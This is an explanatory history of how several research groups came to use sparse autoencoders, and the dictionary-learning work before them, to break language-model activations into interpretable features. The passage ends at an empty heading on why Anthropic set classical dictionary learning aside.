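# The near-simultaneous invention of sparse autoencoders for language model features, 2022 to 2023

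## Features, superposition and what a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to split that activity into parts a person can read. Three groups applied the idea to language models within ten months. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture posted the first account, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), a team formed around the open research collective EleutherAI and the mentoring programme MATS, tested the method on public models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models,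 published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which they split one layer of a small language model into thousands of features. The three designs differ in detail, but each has one wide hidden layer and a two-part training loss. All three groups built them to undo superposition, a suspected property of neural networks.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model of the transformer type reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For every token it carries a list of numbers, a vector, from the bottom of the network to the top. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds to it in two steps: an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,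 write the addition that the MLP makes as

Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the residual stream, the W's and b's are matrices and vectors learned in training, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. σ outputs a list of numbers, the MLP activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the residual stream is 128 numbers long and the MLP has 512 neurons. One can picture any such list as an arrow in an "activation space" that has one dimension for each entry in the list.

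There is some reason to expect single MLP neurons to be meaningful, but much less reason to expect this of single entries in the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the argument for word embeddings, and it also applies to the residual stream. If we multiply the vectors by an invertible matrix and build its inverse into the weights that read them, the model computes exactly what it did before, so nothing is special about the original coordinates. The same change doesn't generally work for MLP activations, because the activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately.

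In practice, neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who sees it fire learns only that one of these four may be present. Polysemantic neurons also occur in image classifiers. In Inception v1, a single neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

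Researchers therefore looked for a better unit than the neuron. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and the three groups treated each feature as a direction in activation space. The strength of a feature is how far the activation vector extends along its direction, and the contributions of several features add up. A neuron that responds to one thing is the special case in which a feature's direction lies along a single axis.

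"Property of the input" is a loose definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and anything to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not insist on it. The first is too broad, since "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. The assumption that features are represented as directions is also open to question. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, and regard the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

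### Superposition

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If a layer of 512 neurons holds several thousand features, the features have to share neurons, so one would expect to find polysemantic neurons.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A model can therefore represent more than n features if it lets their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it appear slightly active as well.

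Whether superposition is worth the interference it causes depends on how rarely the features occur. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with an output ReLU. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

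The geometry of an exact pentagon helps explain the result. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, projecting onto each arrow gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from all five values and applying ReLU leaves only the active feature, with a strength of 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are both active with strength 1, the projections give 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the inactive feature between them. The same subtraction and ReLU then leave only the inactive feature.

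So the code works when one feature is active at a time, but can fail badly when two are active at once. If every feature is active on one input in ten, independently of the rest, a given pair is active together on one input in a hundred. If every feature is active on one input in a hundred, that falls to one in ten thousand. Rare features therefore seldom interfere with each other when packed together, and many properties of text, such as being Korean or being part of a citation, are rare.

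Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that features at right angles to each other also produce them if the feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. For example, if two such features in two neurons are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and they add that the methods used to find features in superposition can return interpretable features even when there is no superposition. A successful sparse autoencoder is therefore weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it may appear.

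### The dictionary learning problem

Suppose all the same that some layer of n neurons does hold m features in superposition, with m larger than n. Then every activation vector x should satisfy

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on that input, b is a fixed offset, and on any one input only a few of the fᵢ differ from zero. The researcher has a large pile of x's and nothing else. The task is to find the directions and the strengths together. This is dictionary learning, also known as sparse coding: finding a set of directions, the dictionary, such that every data vector is close to a weighted sum of only a few of them. A dictionary with more directions than the data have dimensions is overcomplete.

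A given x can be written as a weighted sum of n independent directions in exactly one way, but an overcomplete dictionary, which has more than n directions, allows infinitely many. All of these sums reproduce x perfectly, so the choice among them depends on requiring that few strengths be nonzero. Finding the sum with the fewest nonzero strengths by search is impractical. Even someone who knew all the directions in a dictionary of 4,096, and knew that five were active, would face nearly ten quadrillion possible sets of five. Bricken and colleagues observe that the exact problem is NP-hard, which in practice rules out solving it directly for billions of vectors.

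The standard tools for summarising data do not help either. Principal component analysis, the best known of them, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. In n dimensions it can return at most n directions, and Conjecture gave this limit of dimensionality reduction as the reason to turn to sparse coding. The directions must also be perpendicular to one another. Features in superposition cannot all be perpendicular, so the directions it returns might not include the direction of any feature.

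### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network trained to output a copy of its own input. Engineers usually make the hidden layer in the middle narrow, which forces the network to compress. A sparse autoencoder has a hidden layer wider than its input, and the pressure comes from a penalty on activity instead. In its generic form it computes

f = ReLU(Ex + c)

x̂ = Df + b

and training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c to minimise, on average over the data,

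L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first line is the encoder, which turns an activation vector x into m non-negative feature strengths. The second is the decoder, which is linear and has the same form as the dictionary equation. The columns of D are the directions dᵢ, and x̂ is their weighted sum plus the offset. The three groups made different choices about the offsets and whether E and D share weights. The ratio of m to n is the expansion factor. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on their 512 neurons with expansion factors from 1 (512 features) to 256 (131,072 features).

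The first term of L is the squared reconstruction error. Training on this term alone would not produce useful features, because a hidden layer of 2n units can reach zero error by storing the positive and negative parts of each neuron separately and recombining them at the output. The resulting dictionary would consist of the original neurons and their negatives.

The second term, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the absolute strengths. Ideally, it would penalize the number of nonzero strengths, but, as Barez and colleagues explain, that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent, which improves a network by following slopes, cannot use it. The L1 penalty has the same slope at every positive strength, however small. If a unit improves the reconstruction by less than it adds to the penalty, training keeps pushing its strength towards zero, and ReLU allows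 it to reach exactly zero. The coefficient λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

All three groups fixed the length of each dictionary direction (a column of D) at 1. Otherwise, the network could double the length of every column and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the output or making the strengths any sparser.

Older dictionary learning methods run a fresh optimisation for each data vector to find the strength of each dictionary entry. A sparse autoencoder's encoder instead learns to estimate these strengths in one pass, using a matrix multiplication and a ReLU. This makes it practical to process billions of vectors, but it makes the strengths approximate. Hidden units can also become dead neurons, which no longer activate on any input, so their dictionary entries represent nothing. Since a dead neuron's output is always zero, no gradient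 reaches it and ordinary training cannot revive it. Barez and colleagues put the share of dead units in a poorly tuned sparse autoencoder at 10% to 50%.

### Three features in a plane

The smallest case that shows the penalty at work has three features in two dimensions. Take three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

They cancel: d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0. Suppose that only the first feature is active, with strength 1, so that the activation vector is x = d₁. Adding the same amount t of all three arrows changes nothing, and therefore

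x = (1 + t)d₁ + t d₂ + t d₃

for every t ≥ 0. With t = 0 one feature is active, with t = 5 all three are, and the reconstruction error is zero in both cases. These are the only exact descriptions of x without negative strengths. The L1 cost of each is (1 + t) + t + t = 1 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0. Among infinitely many perfect answers the penalty picks out the true one.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three arrows to stand for red, green and blue. A dark red, with red at one third and no green or blue, lands on the same point of the plane as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. This is a smaller version of the equation above, with an L1 penalty of 1/3 for the dark red and 7/3 for the salmon. A sparse method will always return dark red, which is wrong if the true colour was salmon. The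 penalty imposes sparsity whether or not the data are sparse, so the method depends on the data being sparse. White, which has equal parts of all three colours, lands on the origin, the same point as no colour at all.

The directions were given in the example so far, but a sparse autoencoder has to learn them, and the L1 penalty helps it do so. A description of x can be pictured as a walk from the origin to x in steps along dictionary directions. Since the directions have length 1, the L1 penalty is the length of the walk. The shortest walk is a straight line, which is possible only if a dictionary direction points straight at x. If the data consist of points on the three rays, one feature at a time, a dictionary that contains d₁, d₂ and d₃ achieves the minimum penalty for every point. A dictionary of the two axes and their opposites also reproduces every point, but its penalty for a point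 at d₂ is about 1.37, compared with 1 for the true dictionary. Principal component analysis cannot recover the three directions from these data. If the features are equally common and equally strong, the points vary by the same amount in every direction of the plane, so any pair of perpendicular axes fits equally well.

The example also shows two weaknesses of the penalty. First, it makes strengths too small. For x = d₁, the total loss (1 − f₁)² + λf₁ is lowest at f₁ = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.1 the best value for the autoencoder to report is 0.95, although the true strength is 1. Barez and colleagues call this shrinkage, and it is one reason for the later variants of the method. Second, the penalty can reward a dictionary entry for a pair of features, even though the pair is not one of the features that made the data. Suppose the first two features often occur together. Describing the point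 d₁ + d₂ with its two true features gives a penalty of 2. But the point is only one unit from the origin, so a dictionary with an extra direction pointing straight at it reduces the penalty to 1. Mathematicians can guarantee recovery of the true dictionary when its directions are close enough to perpendicular, but Barez and colleagues doubt that the activations of large language models meet that condition.

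## Sparse coding before 2022, from the visual cortex to language models

Dictionary learning was more than 25 years old when Conjecture posted its report in December 2022, and sparse autoencoders had existed for over a decade. Language researchers had already used both on vectors that represent words. The novelty of the 2022 and 2023 work therefore depends on which vectors the three groups decomposed and why.

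### From image patches to autoencoders

The overcomplete dictionary comes from signal processing. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) credits the idea to Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang, who in 1993 described signals using a few entries from a large dictionary chosen in advance. Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned the dictionary from data instead. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties* (1996), they took small patches of nature photographs and wrote each patch as a weighted sum of patterns. The algorithm held the patterns fixed while it searched for weights that reproduced a patch closely while leaving most weights near zero. It then adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, and repeated both steps.

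The learned patterns looked like short edges with different positions, orientations and widths. Simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex of mammals, respond to much the same patterns. Principal component analysis of image patches gives patterns that mostly spread over the whole patch, unlike anything simple cells respond to. The similarity between the learned patterns and those that simple cells respond to suggested that the cortex might also use a sparse code, but could not prove it.

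Olshausen and Field's follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined dictionaries with more patterns than the images have effective dimensions. Such patterns overlap, so one that fits an image fairly well can get a weight of zero because another fits better. This makes the weights a nonlinear function of the image. Olshausen and Field proposed that this effect explains the mild nonlinearities physiologists had measured in simple cells.

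Accounts differ on when researchers first replaced the search for weights with a trained encoder, as a sparse autoencoder does. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* lists work from 2007 onwards, whereas *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) credits lecture slides by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, whose notes on the subject date from 2011. Ng's version sets a low target for each hidden unit's average activity and penalises deviations from it. But a unit can meet a target for its average activity without being sparse, for example by being half active on every input when the target is 0.5.

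In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) used a linear encoder that keeps only the k largest hidden activities and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active units without an L1 penalty and avoids the shrinkage that penalty causes. On images of handwritten digits and toys, their features gave better classification than several established methods, including denoising autoencoders. They also stressed that encoding was fast enough for problems too large for conventional sparse coding. Ten years later, Bricken and colleagues gave much the same reason for preferring a sparse autoencoder to older dictionary learning methods.

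### Sparse codes for word vectors

Sparse coding reached language research through word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn these vectors from the contexts where words occur, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. A typical vector has 300 entries, and people can rarely interpret an individual entry.

*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) applied sparse coding with an L1 penalty to four sets of word vectors, citing Olshausen and Field for the term "overcomplete". It expanded each GloVe vector from 300 entries to 3,000, of which 91% were zero. About 270 entries per word were still nonzero, hardly fewer than the original 300, so the code was sparse only relative to its length. The sparse vectors nevertheless scored 4.2 points higher than the originals on average, across all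 four sets and seven tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence.

Faruqui and colleagues measured readability with a word intrusion test. A judge sees five words. Four are the highest-scoring words on one dimension of the vectors, and the fifth comes from the bottom half of the ranking. If the dimension has a clear meaning, the fifth word should stand out, as "identity" does among "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". The judges found the intruder in 57% of cases with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

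A word with several meanings still has only one vector in such a table. Arora, Li and colleagues found in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2018) that the vector for a word such as "tie" is close to a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had. They described the senses as lying in "linear superposition" within the vector. They used sparse coding to approximate each 300-dimensional vector as a weighted sum of at most five directions from a shared set of about 2,000, which they called discourse atoms. A word's atoms corresponded roughly to its senses. These codes are much sparser than one with 270 nonzero entries, and closer to what the 2023 papers sought in dictionary learning.

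Gabriel Goh's web essay *Decoding the Thought Vector* (2016) extended the idea beyond words by treating the vectors inside neural networks as sparse sums of readable directions. Lee Sharkey of Conjecture has said that Goh was perhaps the first person to write about the superposition hypothesis. Arora and colleagues could also claim to be first, since they first posted their paper in January 2016, but they wrote about the senses of words, whereas the later hypothesis covers any feature a network represents.

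Olshausen himself joined the work on word vectors as a co-author of *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019), whose first author was Juexiao Zhang. The team used non-negative sparse coding, which builds up each word by adding "word factors" and never subtracting them. Many of the factors had clear meanings. The team also used them to do much better than existing embeddings on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen".

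Abhishek Panigrahi and colleagues produced similar vectors in *Word2Sense* (2019) with a different method, latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model that represents word counts as mixtures of topics. Each dimension of their vectors stands for a sense, and the size of the entry shows how relevant that sense is to the word.

In most of this work, a person has to look at each direction in the dictionary and name it. *Word Equations* (2020) avoids this by using other words and grammatical properties as the dictionary, so every entry already has a name. It represents "carbon", for instance, as 0.79 times "nitrogen" plus 0.3 times "fossil", minus 0.38 times capitalisation, along with smaller terms. Its author, Adly Templeton, later became a core contributor to Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*.

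### SPINE, a sparse autoencoder from 2017

The closest forerunner in design, *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017), predates several of these studies. It trained sparse autoencoders on GloVe and word2vec vectors for 15,000 common words, expanding each vector from 300 entries to 1,000 hidden units, a factor of 3.3. The encoder, decoder and reconstruction error have the same generic form as in the designs of 2022 and 2023, except that the ReLU is capped at 1.

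The sparsity penalty was different. It had two terms:

Σₕ max(0, ρₕ − 0.15)² and Σₕ zₕ(1 − zₕ)

Here zₕ is the activation of hidden unit h on one word, and ρₕ is its average over all words. The first term is a variant of Ng's penalty and is zero until a unit's average activation exceeds 0.15. The second term is averaged over the words and closes the loophole in Ng's approach. It is zero when a unit is fully on or fully off and largest when the unit is half active, so training pushes activations towards 0 or 1.

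Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty and rejected it. To make the dimensions equally coherent, they had to set the penalty so high that reconstruction suffered. They also pointed out that L1 does not depend on how activity is spread among the units. The penalty is the same whether two units are each active on half of the words or one is active on all of them and the other is always zero. Bricken and colleagues, who used L1, had to reset such dead neurons repeatedly during training.

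In the word intrusion test, annotators found the intruder 68% of the time with SPINE's version of the GloVe vectors and 75% with its version of the word2vec vectors. The original vectors scored 23% and 26%, barely better than guessing. Subramanian and colleagues also ran Faruqui's method with 1,000 dimensions, and it scored 28% and 42%, below the 71% in Faruqui's own test. The choice of dimensions may partly explain the gap, because Faruqui and colleagues tested those whose values varied most across the vocabulary, whereas Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 of the 1,000 at random.

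More readable vectors were not always more useful. SPINE's vectors beat the original GloVe vectors on six of seven language tasks, but beat the original word2vec vectors on only three. With 2,000 or more hidden units, the dimensions became easier to interpret, but performance on the tasks fell severely. Subramanian and colleagues noted that, in the extreme case, every word could have its own unit. Such a code would be highly readable but would no longer show what words have in common.

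SPINE thus shows that a sparse autoencoder can find readable directions in learned representations of language. But its data were a fixed list of word vectors. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer, more than 500,000 times as many as SPINE used. Subramanian and colleagues did plan to induce sparsity at several hidden layers of "more sophisticated networks" and study the resulting activations.

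### Dictionary learning inside BERT

A word embedding assigns "apple" the same vector whether the text is about fruit or phones, but a transformer's vector for the word changes with the sentence and from layer to layer. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues proposed that these vectors are also sparse sums of simpler elements, which they called transformer factors. Olshausen was again a co-author, and his research centre at Berkeley also hosted Trenton Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's 2023 paper.

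Yun and colleagues studied BERT, a 12-layer transformer trained to fill in missing words. They collected its residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers per token, at different layers and learned a single dictionary for all the layers. They reasoned that each layer adds to the stream, so information written by an early layer should still be present in later ones.

Yun and colleagues used non-negative sparse coding with an L1 penalty rather than a sparse autoencoder, although *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* lists their work among applications of sparse autoencoders. They alternated between finding the strengths and updating the dictionary, much as Olshausen and Field had done. For each batch of 200 vectors, they ran 1,000 steps of a standard optimisation algorithm called FISTA to find the strengths, then updated the dictionary once. They gave frequent words such as "the" less weight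 so that these would not dominate. Training took 200,000 updates, or about two days on one consumer graphics card.

Some factors picked out one meaning of a word. At the bottom of the network, factor 30 responded to "left" in all its senses, but by layer 4 it responded most strongly to the verb meaning "departed". A simple classifier that used only this factor's strength distinguished this verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3%, but the factor's classifier had a somewhat easier task because it had to handle only one word.

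Other factors responded to patterns in a sentence and emerged gradually across layers. Factor 13 responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". Yun and colleagues checked the 200 contexts in which it was most active at each of several layers. None fit this pattern at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. These figures describe only the strongest activations, and a factor could mean something else when weakly active.

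Yun and colleagues also tested a factor by editing text. Factor 35, which they had labelled "consecutive adjectives", had a strength of 9.5 on a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs", and 0 on a random sentence. Replacing the adjectives with neutral ones, such as "smooth" and "electronic", reduced the strength to 6.2, even though the list of adjectives was still there. Removing the first three adjectives, which broke up the list, reduced it only to 7.8. They took the results as support for their label, but the factor may respond to the enthusiastic language of reviews at least as much as to rows of adjectives.

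The most abstract factors depended on long stretches of text. One responded to the openings of biographies. The team masked random words and fitted a linear model to the changes in the factor's strength, which showed that dates of birth, names, family relations and careers all contributed. Another factor responded to repeated text, whatever its subject. The team published a website where readers could browse the factors, partly to counter suspicion of cherry-picking.

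It is harder to establish whether the dictionary was overcomplete. Bricken and colleagues call it undercomplete, which would mean that it had fewer than 768 factors and could not have shown that BERT represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. But Yun and colleagues write that the number of factors is "typically" larger than the dimension of the vectors, "so that the representation is *overcomplete*", and they never state the number they used. The highest-numbered factor they show is 322, which is compatible with both descriptions. The paper's wording suggests an overcomplete dictionary but does not settle the question. Even with somewhat more than 768 factors, the dictionary might not have been overcomplete for any single layer, because all the layers shared it and some factors were active mainly in the later ones.

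At least one outsider tried to extend the method to GPT-type models, which predict the next token. The blogger credwood adapted the code in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, but did not have the computing power to train the dictionaries. At the time, Anthropic had published results only on toy models. The post describes the BERT study as the most promising work so far in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks.

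### Reading a vector and explaining a computation

Reverse-engineering a model requires more than readable labels for its features. Bricken and colleagues set out three requirements for a useful decomposition. Researchers must be able to describe which inputs activate each feature. They must also understand how each feature affects later layers, and these effects should agree with the description. Finally, the features together must account for a significant part of what the layer does.

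The earlier language studies concentrated on the first requirement. Word embeddings leave little room for the other two, because a table of vectors performs no computation. Faruqui, Subramanian and their colleagues used their sparse vectors in practical tasks, but they trained new classifiers to do so. Good results on those tasks show that the vectors contain useful information, but not how an existing network uses it.

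Yun and colleagues measured how their factors responded to changes in the text, but they did not test what the factors did in BERT's computation. They could have switched off a factor to see how BERT's predictions changed, or replaced BERT's vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions to measure how well it still performed. They offered dictionary learning as a visualisation tool to supplement probing, in which researchers train a classifier to detect a property they have chosen in advance, such as part of speech. Their repetition factor led them to ask how attention relates the features to one another, but they left that question for future research. None of these studies used the learned directions, in place of neurons, as the basic units for reverse-engineering a language model's computation.

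## Anthropic's search for a way out of superposition, 2022 to mid-2023

Anthropic's interpretability team wanted to reverse-engineer language models and needed a more reliable unit of analysis than the neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, published on 14 September 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in small artificial networks and named three ways to deal with it in real ones. Researchers could build models without superposition, apply dictionary learning to ordinary models after training, or combine the two. The team then explored all three, and at first regarded building models without superposition as the cleanest approach.

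### The toy model and the three remedies

The toy network is itself an autoencoder, though a narrow one. It takes a vector x of artificial features, compresses it into fewer dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Because the researchers had made the features, they could see from the columns of W which ones the network stored. Without the ReLU, the network stored only as many features as it had dimensions, always the most important ones. With the ReLU, it began to store extra features once they were rare enough, as in the pentagon of five features in two dimensions.

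In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. Each neuron worked on a single feature when the features were common, but when they were rare enough, the neurons became polysemantic and the network handled more features than it had neurons.

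The team's interest in the problem came from AI safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that no feature related to deception takes part in some dangerous computation. Elhage and colleagues used the term "solution to superposition" for any method that makes such a list possible.

The first remedy was to build models without superposition. An L1 penalty on the hidden activations during training easily removed it in the toy networks, but raised the loss. Elhage and colleagues had little doubt that researchers could do the same in real networks. They saw poor performance as the main risk, and expected a large drop because language models know about many very rare things, such as several of the paper's own authors, whose names probably make up less than one in a million tokens. They thought even a model that performed badly would be useful, since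 its neurons would reveal the true features and researchers could check other methods against them.

Dictionary learning, the second remedy, does not change the model, so it does not reduce its performance. But researchers would not know how many features to look for, and the computation would be enormous. For a large model, the data would form a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and the dictionary might need a thousand times as many entries as there are neurons.

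The argument for a hybrid is that training should settle at the amount of superposition that gives the lowest loss. Because small changes near a minimum have almost no effect, developers could remove a little superposition while barely raising the loss, which would leave less for dictionary learning to undo.

### SoLU and the features it hid

Anthropic had tried to reduce superposition through a model's design even before *Toy Models* appeared. On 27 June 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, introduced a new activation function for the MLP layers of a transformer:

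SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its share. A feature that uses a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but a feature spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This pushes training toward putting each feature on its own neuron.

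On its own, SoLU reduced performance to that of an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller. The team fixed this by following the activation function with LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size. SoLU models then performed about as well as ordinary ones at every size, from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters.

Some of the authors spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at the passages where it fired most strongly, without knowing which type of model it came from. They marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, and the team could not say why.

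The LayerNorm step that restored performance could also reintroduce superposition. LayerNorm divides a vector by the spread of its values, so if SoLU shrinks the whole vector, LayerNorm enlarges it again. A feature spread over many neurons can therefore leave SoLU with small activations that LayerNorm scales back up. The researchers examined the activations before LayerNorm, where such a feature is easy to overlook. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some features more readable while "hiding" others.

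Their test was badly suited to finding hidden features because it used only the strongest activations. A neuron can respond to one thing when it fires strongly and to several when it fires weakly. The team later added a note to the paper saying it had become more pessimistic about this measure, especially as a guide for designing monosemantic models.

### Steering a toy model towards monosemantic neurons

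Two months after *Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) published a more encouraging result. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* found that the same network could learn monosemantic or polysemantic neurons with no difference in loss. Schiefer had also co-written *Toy Models*, and Jermyn later became a core contributor to Anthropic's 2023 paper.

In Jermyn and colleagues' main experiment, each of 512 artificial features was present one time in 64, so about eight were active at once. A random matrix compressed them into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 neurons had to recover the original features. The researchers then activated each feature alone and recorded every neuron's response. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

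Networks trained with higher learning rates had many more monosemantic neurons but reached the same loss. In the most monosemantic network, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron at zero until its input is large enough to overcome the bias, and interference from other features is usually too small to do so. Jermyn and colleagues therefore steered training towards monosemantic neurons by starting all the biases near −1. At first no neuron fired, so no gradient reached the weights. A small decay term then moved the biases slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire and the weights began to train. Networks that started this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate the team tried.

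The method needed more neurons than features, the opposite of the situation superposition is supposed to explain. A language model with many times more features than neurons would need layers many times wider. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the added computation with simple forms of sparsity, but the loss rose substantially. According to Bricken and colleagues, later work on more realistic tasks also suggested that the equal losses were specific to the task Jermyn and colleagues had chosen.

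### Neurons that fire alone and still mean several things

Brian Chen, a core contributor to Anthropic's 2023 paper, ran the experiments that led the team to turn away from the first remedy. He trained language models under such strong pressure for sparse activity that their neurons typically fired one at a time. Superposition requires a feature to use a combination of neurons, so these models should have had no superposition, but their neurons were still polysemantic.

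Chen then devised a small example to explain why. Suppose a model has one neuron, which can only be on or off, and every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D. Each feature determines the next token. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is minus the natural log of the probability the model assigned to the correct token.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty whenever the neuron is on. When it is off, three tokens are equally likely and the loss is ln 3. This happens three times in four, so the average loss is

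¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between. When the neuron is on, they are the tokens for A and B, and when it is off, those for C and D. The average loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so training will favour it even though a single neuron leaves no room for superposition.

The result follows from how much information the neuron provides. Without the neuron, the loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39. The neuron reduces the loss by exactly the information in whether it is on or off, which is greatest when both states are equally likely. If A occurred on half of all inputs, a neuron for A alone would do as well as any other, but most features of text are far rarer. A neuron for a feature that occurs once in a thousand tokens is nearly always off and provides little information. Making it respond to a second,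 equally rare feature as well almost doubles that information.

The difference between the two neurons disappears if we instead measure the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. With the neuron that fires on A, the error is zero a quarter of the time and (⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)² = ⅔ otherwise, for an average of ½. With the neuron that fires on A and B, it is always (½)² + (½)² = ½. This may help explain why Jermyn and colleagues found equal losses, since they used squared error. A sparse autoencoder also minimises squared error, so Bricken and colleagues did not expect it to have the same problem.

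Chen and Chris Olah, who guided the team's research, described two of the trained models in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). In a one-layer model, a neuron responded mainly to three kinds of input: "it's", "and/", and "many of" or "some of". No other neuron distinguished the three cases. The model still made sensible predictions for each, because the residual stream carried the missing information past the MLP layer. Sparsity had moved part of the representation into the residual stream, where it was harder to study.

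For the other model, they prevented this by replacing the residual stream with the output of the MLP layer, which severely reduced performance. One neuron then fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" in "diplomacy". The model used the strength of the activation to tell the two cases apart, predicting words such as "was" and "said" after a weak activation and "acy" after a strong one.

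A network can read such a code with simple arithmetic. For example, if a neuron's value x is 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C, the next layer can score the three possible outputs as x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8. At x = 1 the scores are 1, 0 and −3; at x = 2 they are 2, 3 and 2; and at x = 3 they are 3, 6 and 7, so the correct output always scores highest. The three features lie along the same direction and differ only in how far along it they are, so a method that looks for one direction per feature would not separate them.

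*Toy Models* had predicted that a model without superposition would be inefficient but easy to understand. Chen's models were still hard to understand, despite being inefficient. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture cannot produce a fully monosemantic language model. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiments described, which used small models under pressure for sparse activations. The experiments are good evidence that sparsity during training is not enough, but they do not rule out every other design.

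### Why Anthropic set classical dictionary learning aside

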